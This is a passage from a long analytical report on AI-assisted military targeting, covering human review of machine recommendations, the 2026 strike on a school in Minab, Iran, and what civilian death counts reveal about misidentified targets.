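Software can also make people more careful. Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, showed 120 people aerial-style scenes containing 20 figures, up to three of them armed, and asked them to find the armed ones. In some sessions an object-detection program drew coloured boxes around the figures to mark possible enemies. With the boxes, participants wrongly picked out fewer unarmed people per image. This held for both the sharper-eyed participants and the others.

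Participants did not get significantly better at telling armed people from unarmed ones, so at least some of the improvement probably came from greater caution. Even with the program's help, the less skilled group did no better than the program alone. About one figure in 20 was armed, a far higher share than on most city streets. Participants could also check each box against the picture in front of them, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory.

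The best evidence on a professional making decisions with real consequences comes from a court in Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied nearly 1,900 bail hearings. A tool recommended either release on a signature or a cash deposit, and the judge saw its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. When the tool recommended cash, the judge required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it, so he still overruled about half of the cash recommendations he saw.

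The tool's recommendations did not change how often the judge was wrong. The tool alone would have done worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge was therefore a useful check on its false positives, but he would have done as well without it. He also worked in much better conditions than an officer reviewing targets, because he had a file, a hearing and a defendant who could object.

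### Making review stronger

Writing down their own answer first does not always keep people from being swayed by a machine's. Holbrook's participants did this and still changed more than half of their answers when the robot disagreed. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, reported better results from an experiment that tested several ways of making people think before they accepted a program's advice, including deciding first. These participants over-relied on the program less than those who simply received an explanation with each recommendation, but they disliked the designs that worked best.

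Judging first would help more if reviewers could not quietly change their answers. In Holbrook's experiment, participants' first answers would have caught about 72% of the machine's wrong "enemy" labels, and their second answers about 34%. An army could keep the first answer on record and send every disagreement to a second analyst, who would not know which opinion came from the machine. That analyst's accuracy would depend on what he could see, but someone would at least consider the objection.

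Past use of a tool can also bias an analyst's first judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased program kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away, and applied the same bias to ambiguous cases. Analysts who have spent a year approving one tool's output may therefore share its biases even when they judge a target before seeing its answer. Armies could reduce this effect by keeping some analysts who work without the tool.

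Source data gives reviewers something to check the machine against. The Wisconsin judge and Deza's participants had source data, but officers who approved Lavender's names reportedly did not look at it. The data should include evidence that the tool did not use. An explanation generated by the tool is a poor substitute. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's recommendation whether or not it was right. A target file that lists "frequent changes of phone" and "contact with known operative" is such an explanation. A recording of the calls would let the analyst hear who is using the phone.

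Target reviewers could be tested with planted errors, as airport screeners are. Scanners at many airports add pictures of fake weapons to the images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues showed that short bursts of practice with many items to find and immediate feedback kept people searching carefully through long stretches when such items were rare. For target review, staff could insert known civilians into the list, with invented names and real patterns of calls and movement. If a reviewer rejects 10 of 50, his catch rate is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 33%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is much more than any army has published about its reviewers. The software would have to remove every planted name automatically before the list left the reviewer's desk, because a missed one could lead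 to a strike on a real address.

No public experiment seems to have planted errors in military targeting to test whether reviewers catch them. Armed forces could also copy the Wisconsin trial by withholding the machine's recommendation in a random share of cases. Judging the results would be harder than in a court, where officials learn whether a released defendant reoffends. The army would need to find out afterwards who the people on its list were, so it would have to start with recorded cases where it already knows.

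Capping the number of nominations is the simplest remedy, though the case for it comes more from arithmetic than from experiments. Twenty analysts who work eight hours and spend half an hour on each name can review 320 names a day. If the tool proposes 1,000, the commander can hire more analysts, raise the threshold until the tool proposes 320, or let the time per name fall below 10 minutes. A cap rules out the last option. In Gaza, according to B., superiors shouted for more targets, which set a minimum instead of a maximum. A cap would also need a rule against lowering the threshold to fill it, or it would become a quota.

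A cap leaves some real targets on the unreviewed part of the list, and some of them may fire missiles tomorrow. A commander facing an incoming attack will not accept a cap, and should not. The case for one is strongest when a day's delay matters little, as with a junior fighter asleep at home or an office that will still be there next week.

Training is the remedy armies mention most. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations. The West Point results give some reason to think officers can learn this, but the skill is of little use to an analyst who has 72 seconds and cannot see the intelligence behind a recommendation.

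Such an analyst may still take the blame. Devitt (2022) argues that armed forces risk turning good soldiers into "cooked apples", people whom the system pushes to comply with an algorithm and the public then punishes for the result. On her account, someone is morally to blame for a decision only if he knew the situation, could have intervened and was free to choose. An army could apply that standard by recording, for every target, how long the reviewer had the file open, which sources he looked at and how many recommendations he had rejected that month. If he had never rejected one, an investigator would know to examine his orders as well as his conduct.

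## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had belonged to the base years earlier.

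The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Satellite images and videos showing what the building looked like and what hit the town are public. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command ran the air campaign, has answered questions in Congress. Almost everything else known about what happened inside the military comes from anonymous officials who spoke mainly to the Los Angeles Times, CNN and Bloomberg. Other outlets then summarised their accounts.

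### An hour into the war

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. US officials cited by Amnesty International said the air strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time. The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, pieced together the next hour from interviews, videos and satellite images. When news of the bombing reached the school, the staff began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing. One father came for his 10-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. About ten minutes after leaving with his son, he heard the explosions. The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45.

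Satellite images show damage to at least five buildings in the compound around the school. *Old intelligence and AI?*, an article from The Independent republished by Newswav, counted at least six strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school. A United Nations fact-finding mission said two cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

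President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the U.S. military's investigation had made a preliminary finding that an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school, but months later Trump still said, "I don't think it was us." Cooper came closest to an official admission when he told a congressional committee that the strike on the school "correlated with a U.S. strike" (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*).

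Cooper also called the site an active IRGC base, which is partly right because the school stood inside the same outer wall as an IRGC base. But the Associated Press found that a fence had separated the two for more than a decade. The target list could therefore have identified the compound correctly but misidentified the school.

### How many people died

The published death tolls differ, partly because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war.

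| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors that evening, relayed by a resident | at least 108 | not given |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150, all students | 150 |
| Iranian state media | about 150 the next day, later 168 | not given |
| Airwars, from names it could verify | 157 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| 25 US senators, citing press reports | at least 175 | about 120 |

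The Airwars figure is the easiest to check, because the group spent months matching names to public sources. It identified 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168, and the upper limit is the same as the Iranian state's number. The doctors warned that their count was probably too low, since many bodies were in pieces. American newspapers and politicians have often repeated a figure of 175, which is above Airwars' range.

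### A school with a base's record

Shajareh Tayyebeh was one of more than 30 schools of that name, which Iran set up for the children of families close to the Guard and other state institutions. It also taught local children from Minab. A September 2026 Bloomberg investigation traced the building's conversion in commercial satellite images, as relayed in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan newsletter. Builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website, and Semafor notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

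The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the database of potential targets. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that its central system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and that analysts still enter much of the data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American forces sometimes worked from target data that was 10 or 20 years old.

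According to anonymous officials, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the naval facility in Minab seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Two news organisations received similar accounts, and an official also told the Associated Press that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school. Analysts looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database, according to press reports summarised in a July letter from 25 senators (Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

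The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, a year after the public image with the football pitch. If both reports are accurate, the old picture may already have shown a school, so its age alone does not explain the mistake. Someone viewing a file labeled as a naval facility could easily take a walled yard with painted lines for a parade ground. The analyst who caught the change was evidently willing to doubt the label.

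### Warnings about old records

Three anonymous sources told CNN in July that the target-development software had repeatedly prompted officers to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored the prompts for "expediency". They said this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to Common Dreams' summary of the CNN report, the warnings applied to the database of Iranian targets generally.

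If so, the officers had no special reason to worry about this building. A warning that appears on most files does almost nothing to identify which of them are wrong, and people learn to ignore it. But it is still a good reason to recheck the whole list. If an analyst needs an hour per site to look at a recent satellite image and search the internet, 1,000 targets take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 people. The hour is a guess, and planners had probably prepared more targets than they struck on the first day. But the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

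Finding the 25 people might have been harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

### Approval

The compound was a fixed site, so planners would have chosen it in advance from a list the military had built over decades. Former officers familiar with such lists told Semafor that military lawyers examine the entries and that reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone did, or whether Central Command asked for vetting, the optional check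 on the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' summary of the Bloomberg investigation, whose sources had taken part in the internal review. It also cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The sources said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab file.

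This seems to conflict with CNN's account, in which officers received warnings and bypassed them. Both accounts could be true if the software warned only that records were old, while the staff expected it to flag contradictions between records. No one has said publicly whether the platform CNN's sources described was Maven.

Central Command officers then produced the missile's coordinates from the DIA's data, CNN reported. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that the launch crew loads beforehand, so no pilot was there to see children waiting in the yard. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's report also describes people making the decision with Maven's advice.

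### The missing civilian-harm staff

Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike. The Pentagon had few such specialists left by then. In 2022 it had adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths, which called for mapping where civilians were and analysing risk more carefully before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was making "lethality" a priority. His cuts removed about 90% of the staff who did this work across the department, leaving fewer than 20.

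Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. Cooper confirmed this at a Senate hearing, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, so these figures do not depend on anonymous officials.

The cuts also stopped work on the no-strike lists, which record the hospitals, schools, mosques and other sites that American forces must not hit. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that its staff had been updating the lists, and that everyone knew they were out of date while he was there.

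His account is evidence that the staff were doing useful work but had not finished it before the cuts. The wrong record dated from well before 2025, and several reviews had failed to correct it. Each member of a ten-person team would have had 100 first-day targets to check, which is manageable over a few weeks, though nobody can say whether they would have checked this one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. One former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts.

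### Why the later checks didn't catch it

The known fault was a wrong database record, which described the school as a naval base. As far as anyone has reported, no program analysed the school and classified it as resembling a naval base, unlike SKYNET and Lavender, which analysed people's behaviour and classified them as resembling fighters. Raising a threshold would not have removed the school from the list, because a program that retrieves known IRGC facilities would have treated it as a certain match.

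If the building had still been a base, Maven would very probably have recommended it. It was a school with a base's record, and Maven reportedly recommended it anyway. The recommendation's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so it added almost nothing to the evidence in the file. An officer who treated the intelligence record and the recommendation as separate evidence would have been counting the same record twice.

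Lawyers and planners who judge a target by its file are in a similar position. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 records on a list are wrong, and the list goes through five successive checks. If the checks are independent and each catches half of the errors that reach it, an average of 0.3 errors will get through. If all five checks only reread the same record, all 10 errors will get through.

The collateral damage estimate could have been an independent check, because analysts also consult the no-strike list when they make it. But that list was out of date too, and anyone who believed the school was a military building would have had no reason to count the people inside as civilians.

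A target list can be very accurate and still contain errors like this. If one record in 1,000 was wrong, the list of about 13,000 targets struck in Iran was 99.9% precise, but 13 strikes hit the wrong place. The real number is unknown. Cooper first told senators that Central Command had not investigated any other allegation of civilian harm. His staff then spent a weekend looking into 39 strikes on schools and health facilities that The New York Times had listed, and he reported that, of these, American forces had hit only the school in Minab. A weekend is little time to investigate 39 cases in a country that investigators cannot enter.

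### Old data or too much trust?

Early reports blamed people and their records. On 11 March, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) quoted anonymous sources to that effect for Reuters, and The New York Times reported much the same. A week later, Semafor's sources blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, saying they had missed changes in the images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Semafor argued that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake, since an internet search could have prevented it. That is probably true of a program told to check whether a target is a school, but apparently nobody had set the military's AI to do that, although it had a great deal of AI on the first day of the war.

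Six months later, Bloomberg's sources did not dispute the old record but added that staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, but the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything. The article lists the reliance on Maven as one of three failures, alongside outdated intelligence and the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The first point is hard to dispute, because the DIA owns the database. The second depends on what counts as a fault in the software. If the software worked as designed but officers assumed that it did more, Palantir could be right about its product even though Central Command was using it dangerously.

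Most of the evidence is consistent with both explanations, since they concern different moments. The record was wrong before Maven used it, but whether people working without Maven would have noticed is still disputed. Several analysts reviewed the site after 2019 without fixing the record, which suggests that more human attention of the usual kind might have changed little. But staff who spend hours building a target list have some chance of opening a file and questioning it, and that chance shrinks when the same work takes minutes. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it carried the error into operations at great speed and left less room for verification.

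The sources also have interests in what gets blamed, since officers benefit if it is partly the software, and people who favour military AI benefit if it is a 1980s database. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Semafor's, so their account deserves somewhat more weight, but nobody outside the government can read what the investigators wrote. The evidence that the strike originated with the old record is strong, while there is much less evidence that people failed to catch the error because they trusted Maven, though that is plausible.

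Maven's logs might settle the matter if they show which officers opened the Minab file, for how long, and what the software displayed. The investigators reportedly submitted their report in April. In July Hegseth said the Pentagon would release it "when the appropriate time is right". In October Bloomberg reported that his advisers had told staff to hold it until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon admitted its mistake in less than a month.

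### What the military has changed

Central Command has changed its procedures without waiting for the report. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the command now reviews and updates planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorises a strike, and that it uses more open-source intelligence, such as public maps and websites. In Minab, that would have included the school's own website.

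Palantir has also made dozens of changes to Maven, working with Central Command and the Pentagon staff responsible for the system. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Palantir says the new functions catch errors "that human review missed". Some Central Command staff had reportedly assumed that Maven was already doing something close to this in February.

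The same arithmetic applies to a tool that looks for wrong records as to one that looks for fighters, but a false positive does much less harm because it only wastes an analyst's time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are wrong, and that the tool finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 8 wrong records and about 50 correct ones, a precision of 14%. If each flag takes an hour to check, analysts can remove eight wrong targets in 58 hours. But analysts who find that six flags in seven are false may start to ignore them, as officers reportedly ignored the warnings about old records.

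Maven's new checks can catch a school that the database calls a base only if they compare the record with an independent source, such as a recent satellite image or a public map, rather than another file copied from the same database. Maven also cannot correct the DIA's database, so an analyst still has to fix each wrong entry. Some defence officials told Bloomberg that bad intelligence could still lead to deadly mistakes. According to The Decoder, the DIA gave no direct answer about the flaws or the delay to MARS, and a spokesperson referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

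The reported changes cover software, data and procedure, but don't include rebuilding Central Command's civilian-harm team. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He said that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

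The new procedures may soon have to handle harder cases than old files on fixed bases. By July, according to Axios's sources, Cooper was telling the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of designated targets in Iran. Any replacement list will contain sites that analysts have studied for weeks instead of years. The war has also changed what many buildings are used for, so a barracks that soldiers left in March could be sheltering families by August.

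## What counts of the dead show about wrong targets

Several researchers have tried to estimate from death counts how often armed forces choose the wrong target, but deaths are a poor measure of it. Many mistaken strikes kill a few adults in places no reporter reaches, and the attacker may record the dead as fighters. The strike on the school in Minab became known because the building was a school and reporters could identify the dead by name.

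### Why precision in the field is hard to measure

Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. If doctors take biopsies only from patients with a positive scan, nobody finds the cancers the scan missed, so the scan looks better than it is. Armed forces have a worse version of this problem because they attack people on a target list and never investigate a comparable sample of people who are not on it, so nobody learns the miss rate or the false positive rate.

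Precision is hard to measure, even though it concerns only the people flagged, because the army often doesn't learn who they were. A pilot sees a building collapse, but without troops on the ground nobody collects documents or phones, and the blast may leave little to identify. Families may deny that a dead son fought, and armed groups may claim a dead civilian as a martyr. Even in Afghanistan, where the United States had many troops, reliable counts of civilian casualties start only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper by JCOA, the Joint Staff's lessons-learned division.

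Somebody has to decide how to count the unidentified dead. Suppose strikes kill 100 people whom a tool flagged. The army establishes that 30 were fighters and 5 were civilians, but never identifies the other 65, all adult men. In fact, 25 of those 65 were fighters and 40 were not, so the tool's true precision is 55%.

| How the army counts the 65 unknown men | Fighters | Civilians | Measured precision |
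|---|---|---|---|
| As enemies | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Not at all | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| As civilians | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Correctly, if it could | 55 | 45 | 55% |

The 95% figure would be the same even if all 65 men were civilians. A tool that picked adult men at random could score just as well, because the army would record a mistake only when someone proved it.

In a May 2012 article on the CIA's strikes, Becker and Shane cited several officials who said that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The government later denied doing this automatically. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside the main war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians. By that count, at least 95% of the dead were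 combatants. The government did not name the dead, so nobody outside it can check how it classified unidentified men.

US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said that 110 strikes in Somalia since June 2017 had killed 800 terrorists, PRI (2019) reported, and until April 2019 it denied killing any civilians. That month it admitted that a strike a year earlier had killed two. Amnesty International had just documented 14 civilian deaths in five other strikes. The Intercept (2019) obtained an AFRICOM document showing that the command received 14 allegations of civilian casualties in 2018 and judged two credible. The document and remarks by a former special operations commander suggested that AFRICOM might be classifying all men of military age as combatants. This is weaker evidence than a written rule, but such a practice would help explain why AFRICOM counted 800 terrorists and no civilians among the dead.

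### Operation Haymaker

The most quoted figures on who dies in targeted strikes come from Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against Al Qaeda and Taliban leaders in north-eastern Afghanistan. In October 2015 The Intercept published leaked military slides on the campaign as part of *The Drone Papers*. One slide covers a five-month period in which air strikes killed 155 people. Nineteen were "jackpots", the military's term for the person it was trying to hit. The military labelled the other 136 "enemy killed in action". Over about 14 months, the strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets.

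The slides do not support commentators' frequent claim that nearly 90% of the dead were civilians. The 136 could include a commander's bodyguards, other fighters at the same meeting, his relatives, passers-by, and people whom analysts mistook for him. The anonymous source of the slides said that a dead man kept the "enemy" label unless evidence emerged that he had not been a fighter. So if all 19 jackpots were fighters, the share of fighters among the 155 dead could be between 12% and 100%.

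The slides show that only 19 of the 155 people killed were planned targets, against whom an analyst had built a case. The other 136 died because of where they were. These figures come from one campaign in remote terrain where the military could seldom inspect the results, so they may not apply elsewhere.

### The Israeli intelligence database

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli military database of people the military considered members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database listed 47,653 names, about 8,900 of them marked as dead or probably dead. By then Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 people killed, so those 8,900 were about 17% of the dead.

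The other 83% were not necessarily all civilians. The database omits fighters from smaller groups, recruits whom Israeli intelligence had not yet identified, and fighters whose deaths it did not know about. The civilian share could also be higher than 83%, because the ministry's count omits people still buried under rubble, and if a tool such as Lavender put some of the names into the database, a rescue worker wrongly listed as an operative would count here as a dead fighter. Israeli politicians and generals had spoken of up to 20,000 dead militants, which would be 38% of the total. An intelligence officer who had accompanied troops told the reporters that soldiers labelled people terrorists after their death. The army said that figures in the article were wrong but did not say which ones. It gave no alternative figures, so the database is the best evidence available of how many fighters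 Israel could name.

The share of fighters among the dead is well above the 2% or so expected if strikes had ignored who was present, since the names in the database make up about 2% of Gaza's population. But some of the fighters died in ground combat, and the figures cannot show how precise the target lists were. If an army bombs 100 listed people, all of them fighters, and each strike also kills five bystanders, the dead are 100 fighters and 500 civilians. If only 50 of those listed are fighters and each strike kills two bystanders, the dead are 50 fighters and 250 civilians (50 wrongly listed and 200 bystanders). Civilians are 83% of the dead in both cases, although the list's precision is 100% in the first and 50% in the second. Accepting fewer bystander deaths would save civilians in both cases, but a better list would help only in the second.

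### Wrong target or bystander

Some researchers have separated the two causes by examining incidents one at a time. CNA, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, holds the largest collection, the 2,000 or so cases that Devitt and colleagues drew on. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, report that the military in Afghanistan assumed civilians died because they were near a real target, but in about half of the cases the people it had aimed at were civilians. They think this assumption explains why the military's measures to protect civilians between 2006 and 2008 failed.

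JCOA goes slightly further and calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The two findings are not independent, because Larry Lewis wrote both papers. Both cover checkpoint shootings as well as air strikes, and neither measures how often analysts with a target file misidentify a target.

The military's own files from the war against the Islamic State showed something very different. Azmat Khan, a reporter for The New York Times, obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria and published her analysis in December 2021. She also visited about 100 of the places hit.

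| Where the figures come from | Share caused by misidentification |
|---|---|
| Afghanistan, CNA's case reviews | about half of incidents |
| Iraq and Syria, the military's assessments | 4% of incidents |
| Iraq and Syria, sites Khan visited | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of the dead and injured |

The wars differed, and Khan's sites were not a random sample. But misidentification is also the error a military is least likely to find in its own files. If a strike on a weapons store kills a child next door, the video may show the child. If analysts mistake a family home for a weapons store, they expect the people inside to be fighters and may count the dead as fighters without investigating. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a law review article, sorts errors in American strikes into similar classes, such as misidentified targets, undetected civilians and secondary explosions. It also lists reliance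 on inadequate video as a weakness of the investigations.

An earlier study by Khan and Anand Gopal, *The Uncounted* (2017), avoids part of this problem because it did not start from complaints. It is one of the few studies that also count the strikes that harmed nobody. Khan and Gopal went to three areas of northern Iraq soon after the Islamic State had left and tried to find every air strike. They identified 103 by the American-led coalition. One in five had killed civilians, compared with one in 157 by the coalition's account. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, or about ten, they could find no sign of an Islamic State target nearby, so these looked like strikes on the wrong place. Some of those places may have held a target that had since moved, and the estimate leaves out mistaken strikes that killed no civilians, such as one on an empty house.

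Official and outside totals for the same war are just as far apart. The coalition has acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to connect a targeting tool with civilian deaths concerns Somalia, where US special forces received Maven's object-detection software in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts here come from a summary of his article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

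| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19. The change in the last row is also small for so few strikes, since chance alone would produce a gap of this size roughly one time in four if the risk per strike had stayed the same.

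The bigger obstacle is that the rules also changed. Under President Obama, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. On 30 March 2017 The New York Times reported that President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This removed the near-certainty rule there, according to The Intercept (2020), though the White House would not confirm it. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have made strikes more frequent and more dangerous without any software.

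The loosened rules had been in force for about eight months when Maven arrived, so the "before" column mixes strikes under both sets of rules. Comparing only those eight months with the period after December 2017 would remove some of the confusion, but it would leave few strikes in the "before" column. Nobody has published which strikes in the second column used Maven, and the special operators in Somalia disconnected the early software for a time.

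The counts also depend on how thoroughly people investigated. Airwars draws on news reports, social media, military statements and the work of other monitors. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), which compiled Airwars data, found 329 likely American strikes, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245. A nine-month Airwars review of its Somalia records raised the number of civilians reportedly killed since 2007 to as many as 280. Closer attention after 2017 could therefore have raised the figures in the second column. It also raised those in the first, because two of the strikes in Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) date from October and November 2017.

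Shabibi accepts that the figures cannot show that Maven caused the deaths. He concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and that conclusion is sound. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no figures.

A similar comparison would be harder for the current campaign in Somalia. The United States has carried out at least 104 strikes there in 2026, but AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

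### The Pentagon's count for 2025

Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on the civilians its operations killed. The report for 2025 counts 153 deaths, excluding anyone killed in the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). All 153 died in three incidents during a seven-week campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Five were killed at a house in Sanaa, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre.

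The official tolls for these incidents are close to the outside ones. Airwars had counted at least 84 dead at the port, and its first count for the house was lower than the Pentagon's. The campaign totals differ because the Pentagon accepted so few incidents. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the campaign's toll at 224 or more, in at least 30 incidents among more than 1,000 strikes. Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military. An official count that relies on such referrals depends largely on what outsiders find, and they are more likely to hear of 80 deaths at a port than of one on a farm.

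The three incidents also show that a death toll reveals little about target selection. Most of the dead at the port worked there, and the Americans meant to destroy the port. Local sources named three children among the dead at the house. Their father may have been a Houthi member, so the children were probably bystanders. The detention centre looks most like a wrong target, since it is hard to see why anyone would knowingly bomb 68 detainees. A nomination tool with perfect precision might have prevented that strike without changing the other two.

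### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

Lewis has spent years studying how soldiers kill civilians by mistake, and he thinks software could prevent some of these deaths. Lewis and Ilachinski start from the causes in CNA's files and look for narrow tasks a program could do. They suggest four to begin with:

- warning the crew when someone walks into the target area while they are zoomed in on the target;
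- comparing new images with those behind the collateral damage estimate, to spot, for example, extra cars outside a house;
- noticing that the vehicle a drone is following is no longer the one it started with;
- recognising protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent.

The third tool on Lewis and Ilachinski's list would catch some wrong targets, and the fourth might too if analysts had mistaken a hospital for a command post. The other two mainly protect bystanders. Lewis and Ilachinski tested their list against the Kabul strike of August 2021 and concluded that such tools might have helped to prevent it.

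Supporters can also point to the mistakes people make without help. Devitt and colleagues, who include Lewis, describe the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. The hospital had reported its location and was on the no-strike list, but Americans still took it for a military target. A program that checked every set of coordinates against the list would still do so under fire. Protective symbols are harder for both people and software to recognise, because many aircraft use infrared cameras that do not show a red crescent's colour. Devitt and colleagues also warn that an enemy could deceive such programs and that algorithms go out of date.

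Palantir already has a check for civilians near a target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the customer chooses the radius, the lists to search and how many times to check, so the check's value depends on settings that a commander in a hurry can relax.

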